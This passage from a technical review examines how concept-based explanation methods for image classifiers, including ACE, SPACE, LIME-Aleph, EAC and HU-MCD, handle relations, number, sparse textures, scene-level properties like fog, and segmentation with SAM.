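Another experiment comes closer to testing structure. Ge and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of toy buses, military vehicles and tanks, with 1,000 images per class and each class shown in only one pose. The network was 50% accurate on a test set with all three poses. In VRX's explanations of most of the errors, the parts counted in favour of the correct class but their arrangement counted against it. Adding 450 images of military vehicles in all three poses raised accuracy to 60%, while adding 450 in the original pose left it at 50%. This fits VRX's explanations, but the researchers had created the pose problem themselves, and turning a toy vehicle changes how its parts look as well as where they are.

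He and colleagues let people edit the graphs and then trained the classifier to follow the edited versions. For three aircraft carriers that a network often confused, accuracy rose from 69% to 74%, from 71% to 76% and from 59% to 66%. The same procedure without edits gave no improvement. For the second carrier, people changed only the edges, which suggests that relations can be useful to a classifier. But with 70 test images per class, each gain amounts to only three to five images, and the researchers edited all three graphs together. The experiment also taught relations to the classifier, so it provides little evidence of which ones the classifier had learned before.

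CoReX has a similar gap. Finzel and colleagues switched off filters in the network to test whether the concepts in the rules mattered. Their most striking result came from a set of faces in which one class had the eyes, nose and mouth in the usual places and the other had them swapped around. With only the irrelevant filters off, the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.99 on both training and test images. Switching off the filters named in the rules as well lowered it to 0.30 on the training images and 0.67 on the test images. The score hardly changed on teapots and tissue samples.

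Switching off a filter removes a feature wherever it occurs, so this doesn't isolate the relation between two features. But both classes of face contain the same parts, so a network that separates them almost perfectly must be responding to where the parts are, or to traces left by the editing. It needn't be using the particular relations in Aleph's rules. CoReX also lets users forbid a relation, but this changes only the rules, not the network.

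An older method tests relations directly on the classifier. Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, point out that a heatmap highlighting a green block and a blue block doesn't show whether the class depends on the presence of both blocks or on their arrangement. Their method, LIME-Aleph, swaps the blocks and runs the classifier again.

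They used artificial images, 32 pixels square, with small coloured squares on a red background. They trained a convolutional network to recognise images in which a green square is to the left of a blue one, and it reached 93% accuracy. To explain one of its decisions, LIME-Aleph goes through these steps:

1. It divides the image into grid cells and uses LIME, a method that blanks out regions and observes how the score changes, to choose the three most important cells.
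2. It records the colour of each cell and lists relations between them, such as "left of" and "directly on top of".
3. For each relation, it swaps the two cells in the image and passes the new image to the classifier.
4. It labels the new image as a positive example if the class score is at least 0.8 and as a negative example otherwise.
5. It gives the examples to Aleph, which looks for a rule that separates them.

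For one image, this produced three positive and four negative examples, and Aleph found the right rule, that a green square is to the left of a blue square. An image and its swapped version contain the same pieces in a different order, so a collection of patches can't distinguish them. Because the labels come from the classifier, the rule describes how its output changes.

The method did less well on towers, which had to have a blue square at the bottom and a green and a cyan square on top in either order. The classifier was right 98.7% of the time, but Aleph's rule, which agreed with 9 of the 11 examples, captured only that the cyan square can't be at the bottom. When Rabold and colleagues included a fourth cell, the rule became that cyan is above blue, which is true of every tower but also of many images that aren't towers.

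LIME-Aleph can find only relations on a list someone has given it. Swapping cells is easy only because they are all the same size. Rabold and colleagues note that objects in real photographs have irregular outlines and are much harder to swap. Swapping a cup with a laptop would leave gaps and odd edges, and the classifier might respond to those instead.

### Relations inside networks

Leaving out relations is a loss for a patch-based method only if classifiers represent them. In *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*, Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2020) found some reason to doubt that classifiers do so reliably. They distinguish perceptual concepts, which can apply to one thing, from relational concepts, which need at least two. Their review found that neural networks still had trouble with relational tasks, and that networks that seemed to succeed might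 have exploited flaws in the datasets. They expected attention, the mechanism by which a transformer's tokens exchange information, to be an important part of the solution.

Evidence from inside vision transformers supports that expectation. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied networks they had trained further to judge whether objects are the same. In the harder of two tasks, each image had two pairs of coloured shapes, and the network had to determine whether the pairs showed the same relation, which they did if both pairs matched or neither did. This required judging each pair before comparing them. Transformers pretrained with CLIP on captioned images or with DINOv2 on unlabelled ones got at least 97% right on new images.

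In the early layers of the CLIP network, the tokens of an object mostly drew on other tokens of the same object. Around the fifth and sixth layers, they began to draw on the object it was paired with. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the tokens' vectors to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. This gave them one direction for "same" and another for "different", much like CAVs. At layer 5, adding the "different" direction to a matching pair reliably made the network treat it as mismatched. Adding the direction a pair already had did not flip the answer.

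So this network had a concept of sameness and used it. Sameness is a relation between two shapes, and the tokens came to carry it by exchanging information with the other shape. A segment-based method could not have found this concept, because it cuts out each shape and passes it through the network alone.

The researchers found similar directions in DINOv2 but not in the other networks they tried. The comparison worked on some artificial combinations of known colours and shapes, but not on random vectors. The most important limitation is that they had trained these networks on the task with simple shapes, so the results don't establish that a network trained only to name objects represents or uses sameness.

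### Number inside networks

Some evidence about number comes from networks that nobody trained to count. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) recounts that researchers found units in the last convolutional layers of an ImageNet classifier that responded selectively to particular numbers of items. Others then found such units in untrained networks. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) shuffled the filter weights of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, showed it patterns of 1 to 30 dots, and still found units tuned to number (*Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*).

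These findings may partly be due to chance, since many units can seem to prefer a number when the sample of images is small. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that 12.8% of the units in an untrained network passed the usual test for number selectivity, compared with 9.6% in a trained one. The untrained network's share fell rapidly as the sample grew, until too few units passed to support the claim.

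Removing units is a stronger test, which Nasr and Nieder (2021) used in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*. They found units in an object-recognition network that responded most to empty images and less and less as the number of items grew. Removing these units impaired the network's judgements of zero specifically. The units therefore mattered when the network was tested on number, but it may not rely on them to classify objects.

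Training on photographs also seems to affect whether a network encodes number. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* (2023) reports that groups of units in a trained AlexNet encoded the number of things in real scenes, while those in an untrained one did not. Its explanation is that learning to recognise objects involves separating them from the background, which also makes them countable. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) extends the comparison to twelve network designs, including convolutional networks and transformers, and ten kinds of training, from random weights and shuffled labels to ordinary ImageNet training. *Neural Tuning for Ordinal Processing* (2026) found that some units in an image classifier were tuned to order, such as first, second or third.

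Other recent work concerns models that answer questions about images in words. *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI* (2025) reports that even the most advanced of these models had trouble judging how many items a picture contains. *Counting Circuits* (2026) found that the models it tested struggled to count fewer than ten black dots, although it also identified groups of attention heads essential for counting.

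A model may encode the number of items in an image even when its answer is wrong. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) used 10,800 synthetic images and found that a simple classifier could predict the number of items from early layers of the image encoder. The models differed mainly in how they later turned this information into words. The paper describes its evidence as correlational.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that encoding a number and using it can be very different things. Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer to count one to ten black shapes, which it did without error, and then copied the vectors of single tokens from one image to another. In one experiment, the first image had two shapes, and the second was the same image with one shape removed. The remaining shape had the same appearance and position in both. When they copied its vector from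 the first image to the second in the middle layers, the network's answer for the second image changed from one to two.

Yet a linear classifier could recover little about the total from those vectors. In the last layers, the classifier could recover the total from the shape's vector more than 90% of the time, but copying that vector no longer changed the answer. A search for directions that predict number could therefore select a layer where the information doesn't affect the answer and miss one where it does.

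The copied vectors didn't carry an exact count either. With three shapes in the first image and one in the second, copying the remaining shape's vector raised the answer to two but never to three. Still, a single shape's vector depended on how many others were in the picture. ACE passes each segment through the network alone, so the shape's vector would be the same whether it was cut from the image with one shape or the image with three.

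## Which textures can a patch represent?

ACE can find some concepts that spread over a large area. Ghorbani and colleagues report zebra stripes, asphalt and lionfish skin among its results. Stripes cover most of a zebra, but a small piece of the flank still shows black and white stripes and their spacing. A small piece of a muddy trail shows only one print or none. Whether a segment can represent a spread-out texture therefore depends on how densely the texture repeats.

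### Texture as an average

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, define texture in a way that makes this precise. A texture is stationary, meaning that its statistics are much the same wherever one measures them, so a description of it should ignore position. They use the Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a feature map is active at the same positions:

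Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

Here Fᵢₖ is the activation of channel i at position k. Suppose one channel detects edges between black and white, another detects vertical lines, and the feature map has four positions. On vertical stripes, both channels might have activations (1, 0, 1, 0), so their entry in the matrix is 2. If the stripes move and both channels have activations (0, 1, 1, 0), the entry is still 2. On horizontal stripes, the second channel's activation is zero everywhere, so the entry is 0.

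To test the definition, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the Gram matrices matched those of a photographed texture. Matching layers up to a fairly late stage of the network produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original texture. Matching only the lowest layer produced little more than noise, and using a network with random weights didn't work.

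The definition leaves out some things that people call textures. Gatys and colleagues saw failures on very regular patterns such as brick walls, and *Texture Mixing by Interpolating Deep Statistics via Gaussian Models* (2018) found that Gram matrices can't reproduce textures with structure over long distances. Gram matrices do capture stripes, gravel and fur well.

ACE may be well suited to textures of this kind. If its released code averages each channel over all positions, the vector for a patch is a simple texture statistic. Gatys and colleagues found that matching only such averages, 1,024 numbers in all, produced interesting textures.

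### How many repeats fit in a segment

Dividing the Gram matrix by the number of positions turns its entries into averages. A patch represents a texture well if its averages are close to those of the whole textured area. This requires enough repeats of the texture's basic element, such as a spot. If spots are scattered at random and a patch of a given size contains n of them on average, the number in any one patch typically differs from n by about √n. That is an error of 10% for 100 spots and 50% for four.

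Take a photograph 299 pixels square, the input size of Inception-V3. ACE's three settings give segments about 77, 42 and 33 pixels across. If the spots lie on a regular grid, the average number per segment is the segment's area divided by the square of the spacing:

| Distance between spots | 77-pixel segment | 42-pixel segment | 33-pixel segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 60 | 18 | 11 |
| 25 pixels | 9.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
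| 50 pixels | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 100 pixels | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

When the spots are 10 pixels apart, every segment shows a spotted surface. At 100 pixels, the photograph has about nine spots, and each of the three runs covers all nine. If no spot is split between segments, about 27 of the 145 segments contain one spot and the other 118 contain none. Over 50 photographs, that is roughly 1,350 segments with a spot and 5,900 without. K-means can then form a cluster of single spots and several clusters of plain background, but not a cluster for "spotted", because no segment shows a spotted surface. Scattering the spots at random would help only a little, since about 12% of the largest segments and very few of the smaller ones would contain two or more spots.

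An analyst might still guess the right concept, because Ghorbani and colleagues display each patch above its source photograph, where the other spots are visible. But the TCAV score would measure how the network responds to patches with one enlarged spot. A dalmatian and a white dog with a single black mark on its side could supply nearly the same patches, while a network might tell the dogs apart by the number of spots or the distance between them.

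The same texture can be dense in one photograph and sparse in another. A dalmatian across a field may have spots 10 pixels apart, while one that fills the frame has spots 100 pixels apart. ACE could find "spotted" in the first photograph and only "spot" in the second. No exact spacing separates the two cases, and segment widths are only averages. C4DT's *SLICO Superpixels* describes a variant of SLIC designed to keep superpixels uniform in size across textured and plain regions, which suggests that ordinary SLIC does not keep them uniform. SLIC also follows changes in colour, so it may cut out a bold spot along its edge and leave a patch with no background.

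### Haze, tints and noise

Haze lowers the contrast of a whole photograph, and sensor noise adds grain at nearly every pixel, so almost every segment of an affected photograph shows the effect. Unlike the widely spaced spots, both therefore appear in most patches, but ACE is unlikely to return either as a concept, because k-means groups patches by their largest differences.

Suppose the vectors for trees and road are 10 units apart, and haze moves every vector by 2 units. When two equally large groups a distance d apart share one centre, each point is d/2 from it, so giving each group its own centre lowers the average squared distance by d²/4. Separating trees from road lowers it by 25, while separating hazy trees from clear trees lowers it by 1. K-means will therefore usually separate the contents of the photographs first. With enough clusters, it may also produce "hazy trees" and "hazy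 road", but as two separate concepts rather than a single concept of haze.

Haze is more like a direction in activation space than a cluster. If it shifts the vectors for trees, road and buildings in roughly the same way, a CAV trained on hazy and clear photographs could represent that shift. ACE doesn't search for shared shifts. It can find a colour when a patch contains little else, and Ghorbani and colleagues list blue among its concepts. But a faint blue tint over a busy street changes each patch much less than a patch of car differs from a patch of shop window.

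The importance scores can also be misleading if every photograph of the class is hazy. Most of the random comparison images are presumably clear, so the CAVs for "trees" and "road" may each encode haze as well. If the network relies on haze, both concepts could score high, and the analyst would attribute the scores to the trees and the road rather than to the haze.

Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0*, describe a network that sorts textiles into normal cloth, folded cloth and cloth with gaps. They warn that the network could learn differences in lighting between the classes instead of the defects. If all the folded samples came from a station with a dim lamp, ACE would probably return patches of dim cloth, and an inspector would have to notice that the network was using the dimness.

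### What resizing and grey fill change

ACE enlarges segments to a 299-pixel input, which magnifies the largest segments by a factor of about 3.9, the middle ones by 7.1 and the smallest by 8.9. Zebra stripes 10 pixels wide become 39, 71 or 89 pixels wide. The number of stripes in the patch doesn't change, but the network receives the same zebra skin at three scales, all larger than the original.

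Convolutional filters have a fixed size, so a filter that responds to narrow stripes may not respond to wide ones. Enlarging a segment distorts fine textures more. In the smallest segments, a grain of noise one pixel wide becomes a soft blob about nine pixels wide, and asphalt may lose its roughness and look like a smooth grey wall.

Stretching also changes shapes when a segment's width and height differ. If a segment is 60 pixels wide and 30 tall, ACE enlarges its height twice as much as its width. Round spots become upright ovals, and stripes at 45 degrees to the horizontal steepen to about 63 degrees.

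Even a round segment leaves 21% of its square frame to be filled with grey, and an irregular one leaves more. The border between the texture and the grey fill is an edge that was not in the photograph, and the network's filters respond to edges. The network can therefore represent two patches of different materials as more alike because their outlines are similar.

### Keeping the scale by tiling

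Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, set out to avoid these distortions. They work on industrial quality control, where the camera usually stays in one place and size has a meaning. A small hole in a metal part may belong there while a larger one is a defect. Their method, SPACE, changes most of ACE's steps:

1. It cuts each photograph into a grid of equal squares, regardless of edges.
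2. It computes a Grad-CAM heatmap and, in the experiments, keeps the 10% of squares that the heatmap marks as most important.
3. It repeats each square side by side, like bathroom tiles, until the copies fill the network's input.
4. It groups the tiled images with OPTICS, a clustering method that looks for dense groups of any shape and doesn't need a number of clusters in advance.
5. It computes TCAV scores as ACE does, except that the random examples are tiled squares too.

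Using tiled random examples makes a CAV less likely to encode the tiling itself. Posada-Moreno and colleagues criticise ACE for comparing resized patches with whole images at this step.

Tiling suits dense textures. A square of gravel becomes a larger area of gravel at the original scale, with seams where the copies meet. Posada-Moreno and colleagues advise against using SPACE when the photographs contain features that resemble these seams, and warn that squares smaller than the relevant features give poor results.

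SPACE preserves the size of a sparse texture's elements but not the distance between them. Suppose a photograph 210 pixels wide has one dark spot and SPACE cuts it into a 6 × 6 grid. The square with the spot is 35 pixels wide, and tiling it produces 36 spots, 35 pixels apart. Each spot is the original size, but the network receives a spotted surface that wasn't in the photograph. A photograph with nine widely spaced spots would produce the same kind of tiled image.

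Posada-Moreno and colleagues compared the two methods on concrete with and without cracks, metal nuts with coloured stains, and leather with red marks. They trained three kinds of network ten times on each dataset, then inspected the concepts and judged whether each matched the feature that defined the class. In this table, the ACE figures are for its usual three segment settings, and the ranges cover the different networks and, for SPACE, the different grids:

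| Dataset | Matching concepts per run, ACE | Matching concepts per run, SPACE | Share that matched, ACE | Share that matched, SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked concrete | 6.3–12.4 | 3.0–15.0 | 45–83% | 86–100% |
| Stained metal nuts | 2.4–3.8 | 0.7–1.3 | 23–37% | 43–100% |
| Marked leather | 0.9–1.1 | 0.3–1.1 | 9–11% | 13–100% |

A higher share of SPACE's concepts are relevant, but mostly because it returns fewer irrelevant ones. On metal nuts, ACE found more relevant concepts than SPACE, and on leather it found about as many. SPACE's heatmap step removes most of the background before clustering, which could explain much of its advantage even without tiling. The two methods differ in their patches, selection and clustering, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The researchers also judged their own method's concepts by eye, although a crack or a red stain is easy to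 recognise.

The importance scores are stronger evidence that ACE's processing of patches causes problems. One network separated cracked from sound concrete with 99.9% accuracy, and cracks were the only obvious difference between the classes. In three example runs with different segment settings, about 80% of ACE's concepts showed ordinary concrete, a dense texture that it finds easily. Most of its crack concepts had TCAV scores close to zero, and no concept scored above 0.61. SPACE returned a single crack concept in each of two runs, each with a score of 1.0. Posada-Moreno and colleagues attribute ACE's low scores to the segmentation, the padding and the resizing. SLIC may well contribute by placing segment boundaries along the crack, which splits it between segments.

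SPACE also did better than ACE on photographs of cast metal parts from an industrial partner. The defects were pinholes, tiny pores in the metal. SPACE found them using squares 100 pixels wide and squares half that width, while ACE never isolated them. Patch size alone can't explain this, because ACE's segments averaged about 64 pixels across at one setting and 127 at another. SPACE also showed that the network relied on yellow lines along an edge and on letters on the back of the parts. The manufacturer had made the defective parts in a different mould, so the network could identify them by the mould instead of the pinholes.

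These datasets test small features on a plain or textured background, and none has a class defined by a sparse texture. The leather results come closest to showing what ACE does with a strongly textured surface. Posada-Moreno and colleagues say that rescaling magnified the effect of patch geometry there, and that this geometry became a common factor in the clustering. SPACE also missed the red marks in some runs.

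*ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022) describes a related method that avoids both resizing and tiling. It passes the whole photograph through the network, enlarges the feature maps of several layers to the photograph's size, and joins them to give every pixel a vector describing it and its surroundings. It then clusters the pixels by these vectors. If a receptive field covers several spots, a pixel's vector can encode a spotted surface even when the spots are 100 pixels apart. But the method still uses k-means, so trees and road could still outweigh a faint haze in the clustering.

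### One ocean, three concepts

Dense textures can cause the opposite problem, in which ACE returns several concepts where a person would expect one. For example, Ghorbani and colleagues found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces. These are three different textures by the definition of Gatys and colleagues, because waves, flat water and glare have different statistics. All three are water, but a method that compares appearance won't necessarily group them.

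Differences in segment size could also explain some of the split. In a rough sea, a large segment may include several waves, while a small one may fit between two crests and show only smooth water. After resizing, the small one could look like calm sea. Ghorbani and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

The three concepts' similar TCAV scores don't show whether the network treats them as one, since two unrelated concepts can both score 0.9. A better test would be to compare the CAVs directly and check whether their sensitivities rise and fall together across photographs. If they did, merging the clusters would lose little.

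More recent evidence suggests that such splits are to be expected. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) used 12 convolutional networks, including Inception-V3, to compute Gram matrices for 5,640 texture images that people had sorted into 47 categories, such as "striped" and "blotchy". They then grouped the images into 47 clusters by the similarity of their matrices. Even the best clusters provided only about 2.7 of the 5.5 bits needed to identify an image's category, leaving on average as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely categories.

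de Paolis and colleagues clustered whole images, so neither segmentation nor resizing into patches could have caused the mismatch. Their result doesn't apply directly to ACE, which compares patches by their activations and not by Gram matrices. It does show that a network's texture statistics can group images quite differently from the words people use for them.

Splitting a texture can also make it disappear from ACE's results. Suppose ocean appears in 30 of the 50 photographs and supplies 270 segments. If these form one cluster, ACE keeps it because it appears in more than half of the photographs. If k-means divides them into three clusters, each with 90 segments from 10 photographs, none meets any of ACE's conditions, so ACE discards all three.

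## Do better segmentation models help with scene-level and abstract concepts?

SLIC divides a photograph by colour and position, so it may cut a wheel in half or join a sleeve to the wall behind it. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, follows the outlines of objects much more closely. Given a point or a box in a photograph, it returns a mask marking the pixels of the object there. It can also divide a whole photograph into objects and their parts. Replacing ACE's superpixels with SAM's masks makes explanations easier to understand, but some concepts have no mask of their own, however accurate the segmentation is.

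### A mask over the whole photograph

In a photograph of a foggy street, the fog affects nearly every pixel, so the right mask for "foggy" covers the whole frame. If the street is also rural and deserted, "rural" and "deserted" have the same mask. Cutting along it returns the entire photograph, including the road, lamp posts and parked car, so the mask doesn't separate any of the three concepts from the rest of the scene.

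Segmentation works by finding differences within a picture, such as the edge between a car and the road. A scene-level concept is mostly the same across a picture and differs from one picture to the next. The contrast that would reveal the fog is between foggy and clear photographs, and no boundary inside a single photograph can capture it. (There are partial exceptions, such as a bank of fog over one side of a harbour.)

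A discovery method could also treat each whole photograph as a segment. With ACE's usual settings, this would add 50 points to the existing 7,250. Each new point would describe everything in its photograph, so the clustering would probably group photographs by larger differences, such as city versus countryside, rather than by light fog, just as haze is obscured by larger differences among patches. If all 50 photographs were foggy, there would be no contrast between foggy and clear scenes to find.

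Having no mask is different from having a poor one. The ways in which a segment can fail to represent a concept call for different remedies:

| Problem | Example | Does a better mask help? |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary is in the wrong place | SLIC splits a crack in concrete between segments | Yes |
| The evidence is in several pieces | Muddy prints on a kitchen floor | Yes, if one mask can include all the prints |
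| The region has an outline, but its meaning depends on its surroundings | The suitcase that holds up a stack | Only if the network also sees the surroundings |
| The concept belongs to the whole picture | A foggy street | No |

Once a program cuts the suitcase out of the image, nothing in the patch shows that other suitcases were resting on it. This problem is easy to overlook because the suitcase has a clear outline.

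### Explain Any Concept

*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes its method, EAC, as the first to use SAM for concept-based explanation. EAC explains the classification of one photograph at a time and doesn't group regions from different photographs, so a "concept" in EAC is a single region, such as one dog's head, rather than a property that recurs across many images.

EAC measures each region's importance with its Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Let u(S) be the probability the network gives to the class when only the regions in the set S are visible. With n regions, the Shapley value of region i is

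φᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ [1 / C(n−1, k)] Σ_S [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)]

where k runs from 0 to n − 1, S runs over every set of k other regions, and C(n−1, k) is the number of such sets. The formula averages the effect of revealing region i over all the combinations of regions that might already be visible.

Suppose a photograph has two regions, a train and a track. The network's probability for "train" is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.7 with only the train visible, 0.2 with only the track visible and 0.9 with both visible. Revealing the train adds 0.6 if the track is hidden and 0.7 if the track is visible, so the train's value is the average, 0.65. Revealing the track adds 0.1 if the train is hidden and 0.2 if the train is visible, so the track's value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.8, the full rise in probability from both hidden to both visible.

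Twenty regions have more than a million combinations, so Sun and colleagues estimate the values from a sample. Even so, running ResNet-50 on every sampled combination took more than 24 hours for one photograph. EAC therefore trains a small substitute for each photograph:

1. SAM divides the photograph into regions.
2. EAC hides various combinations of regions and records ResNet-50's predictions.
3. A small network learns to reproduce these predictions from a list of ones and zeros that records which regions are visible. Its last layer is an unchanged copy of ResNet-50's.
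4. EAC computes the Shapley values with the small network and shows the regions with the highest values.

The researchers tested the rankings by hiding a photograph and then revealing its regions in order of importance. The score is the area under the class-probability curve, with a maximum of 100. EAC scored 83.4 on both ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. LIME, the best of the superpixel methods, scored 76.6 on ImageNet and 79.0 on COCO. EAC's lead was much smaller in the reverse test, which hides the most important regions first and where lower is better. The scores were 23.8 against 25.3 on ImageNet and 16.6 against 17.0 on COCO.

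SAM's masks may not explain much of this lead. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues kept the masks but replaced their small network with a linear model like LIME's. The score for revealing regions was 78.1 on ImageNet and 74.9 on COCO, so with similar models, the masks did slightly better than superpixels on one dataset and worse on the other. The comparison is rough because EAC's own scores differed between the two experiments, but it suggests that the small network contributed a good deal to the lead.

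The evidence that people prefer SAM's regions is clearer. Six graduate students compared eight explanations for each of 200 photographs, with three students per photograph. At least two of the three agreed on 184 photographs, choosing EAC's explanation for 137 of these and the next most popular method's for 13. For a photograph of a train, EAC showed the train, while other methods showed scattered pixels, a fragment or the entire picture.

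EAC can't name a scene-level concept, though its scores may reflect the concept's effect. Suppose a network detects fog only when an image shows a crisp lamp post nearby and a faded one further away. It gives "foggy" a probability of 0.8 when both are visible and zero when either is hidden. The Shapley formula then gives each lamp post a value of 0.4. These values correctly add up to 0.8, but the explanation lists only the two lamp posts, not the fog or the contrast between the posts.

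Sun and colleagues also warn that EAC depends heavily on the quality of SAM's regions. They report that SAM performed worse on some unfamiliar kinds of image, and hope that versions of SAM for medical and satellite images will help.

### Why HU-MCD returned to segments

By 2025, several methods had stopped using segments and were factorizing activations instead. One of them, multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), accounts for all of a class score, but it displays its concepts as blocky regions aligned with the feature map's grid. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* combines MCD's scoring with SAM's masks, because people found the blocky regions hard to understand. The combined method, HU-MCD, works as follows:

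1. SAM divides 400 photographs of a class as finely as it can, and HU-MCD keeps every mask that covers at least 1% of its photograph.
2. The classifier processes each region without resizing it or filling its surroundings with grey.
3. HU-MCD groups the regions whose vectors lie near the same line, plane or higher-dimensional flat subspace of activation space. The number of groups is the average number of segments per photograph.
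4. For each group, it finds the few directions along which the vectors vary most. These directions define the concept.
5. It divides each class score among the concepts.

The second step avoids most of the distortions that ACE introduces. The mask passes through the network along with the photograph, and the program discards values that depend only on hidden pixels. The first layer, however, receives the unmasked photograph, so its filters, which are 7 pixels wide in ResNet-50, also take in a narrow band around the region. Without this band, the masking procedure could blur an accurately cut tyre into a uniform patch. If a region covers more than a quarter of the photograph, HU-MCD shrinks it slightly, so that a patch of sky doesn't reveal the outline of the aeroplane in front of it.

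The region therefore keeps its original size and proportions, but the network still processes it without the rest of the photograph. The 1% threshold also removes small pieces of evidence. In a photograph 224 pixels square, it excludes any region smaller than a square about 22 pixels wide, so it could remove every print in a muddy trail.

To divide the class score, HU-MCD splits the activation vector f into a part for each concept and a remainder that no concept covers. If w is the vector of weights that the last layer uses for the class, then, apart from a constant,

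class score = w · f = w · f₁ + w · f₂ + … + w · f_K + w · f_rest

A police van's score of 9.0 might consist of 4.5 for bodywork, 3.0 for wheels, −0.5 for road and 2.0 for the remainder. These add up to the full score, but the remainder isn't assigned to any named concept. If the network also responded to an overcast day, that effect could fall into the remainder, or HU-MCD could attribute some of it to the road. The contributions add up exactly only at layers followed only by linear operations, which the paper lists as a limitation.

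The researchers tested HU-MCD, ACE and MCD on ResNet-50 with 41 people recruited online. Each question showed a photograph with one region highlighted and five concepts from the same class, and participants chose the concept that the region belonged to. They answered five questions per method, or 205 per method in total, and also marked which concepts they could recognise:

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
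|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67% | 46% | 50% |
| Recognisable and described differently from the others in the question | 61% | 38% | 38% |

MCD's concepts were often recognisable one at a time but too similar to tell apart. ACE's result doesn't contradict the 99% in its own study, because that task tested only whether each group was coherent. A coherent group can still be hard to distinguish from others in its class, as with the three kinds of ocean.

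The ranking is convincing, but each method's margin above chance is unclear. The paper puts random choice at 20% and excludes participants who scored below that. But participants could choose up to three of the five concepts, and three random choices would include the right one 60% of the time. The ten classes in the experiments were also all animals or vehicles, such as zebra, tailed frog and container ship. These classes favour a method that outlines objects, and they don't test scene-level concepts.

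HU-MCD also did better than ACE, and at least as well as MCD, when the researchers hid or revealed concepts in 500 photographs and measured the network's accuracy. ACE was at a disadvantage because its TCAV scores rank concepts for a whole class, while the other methods rank them for each photograph. One useful discovery was a concept of human hands in the tailed frog class, presumably because people were holding the frogs in the photographs.

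*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* attributes the clearer concepts to SAM's training on masks that people had annotated. This makes the concepts easier to communicate but may limit which ones HU-MCD can discover, because it uses the classifier's activations to group regions but relies on SAM to select them. If the classifier relies on something that people wouldn't outline, such as the strip where a wheel meets the road, HU-MCD may never examine it.

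### Taking segments from the network itself

The Visual Concept Connectome draws its boundaries from the classifier's own features. It groups similar position vectors within each photograph at a late layer, splits the photograph into the resulting regions, and then divides each region using an earlier layer. If the classifier represents the wheel and the strip of road below it in the same way, they can stay in one segment, but people may find the regions less familiar than SAM's.

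SegDiscover (2022) also groups pieces of images by learned features, but it gets the features from a separate encoder trained without labels. It aims to find several concepts in one complicated scene. Its results depend on the encoder, so they describe a particular classifier only if that classifier is the encoder.

Neither approach produces a segment for fog. Fog may change every position vector in a photograph, but both the trees and the road are foggy, so grouping those vectors will still separate trees from road.

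### Does HU-MCD miss textures, colours and subtypes?

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, say that HU-MCD struggles with "textures, colors, or object subtypes" and typically finds coarse concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky". Their own method, which uses a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds activations from a few entries of a large learned set), found "commercial airplanes", "military aircraft" and "jets", as well as "landing" and "flying".

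The way HU-MCD chooses the number of groups makes this criticism plausible. If photographs of airliners have six segments on average, HU-MCD sorts about 2,400 segments into six groups, which is probably too few to separate types of aircraft or colours of paint. An aeroplane cut out of its photograph may also look the same whether it is landing or taking off.

However, Choi and Lim support the criticism with examples rather than a measured comparison, and the two methods differ in more than their use of segments. HU-MCD explained ResNet-50 using 400 photographs per class, while ConceptScope's autoencoder analysed CLIP using the whole ImageNet training set. A larger and more varied collection should reveal finer distinctions. CLIP may also represent "landing" because it learned from captions that mention landing, while ResNet-50 learned only to name classes. If ResNet-50 doesn't represent "landing",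 a good explanation of ResNet-50 should leave it out.

Choi and Lim also object that HU-MCD has no formal way to quantify how a concept relates to the identity of a class or to bias in a dataset. This overstates the problem, because HU-MCD does compute how much each concept contributes to the classifier's score for a class. But it doesn't distinguish concepts that define a class from those that merely appear with it, such as the hands in the frog photographs. The HU-MCD paper proposes testing more fine-grained classes and exploring other settings, and either could show how much of the coarseness comes from the number of groups.

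### What SAM 3 can segment

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent segmentation model that takes a phrase such as "striped cat" and finds every match in a photograph. It produces a separate mask for each object and can also mark every pixel that matches the phrase. These pixels needn't be connected, so the phrase "muddy paw print" could select a whole trail of prints. SLIC's requirement that a segment be in one piece is therefore no longer a barrier, provided someone thinks to enter that phrase.

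The separate masks also make it possible to count coins, since each coin should get one mask whatever its size. SAM 3 gave the right number of objects for 93.8% of images in one counting test and 86.2% in another.

SAM 3 accepts only simple noun phrases (a noun with optional modifiers). Carion and colleagues note that some phrases, such as "brand identity", are vague or depend on context and may not correspond to any region. Others, such as "cozy", are subjective. People can also disagree about boundaries, such as whether a mirror includes its frame. To allow for this, three people annotated each phrase in the main test, and the researchers compared SAM 3's output with the annotation it matched best.

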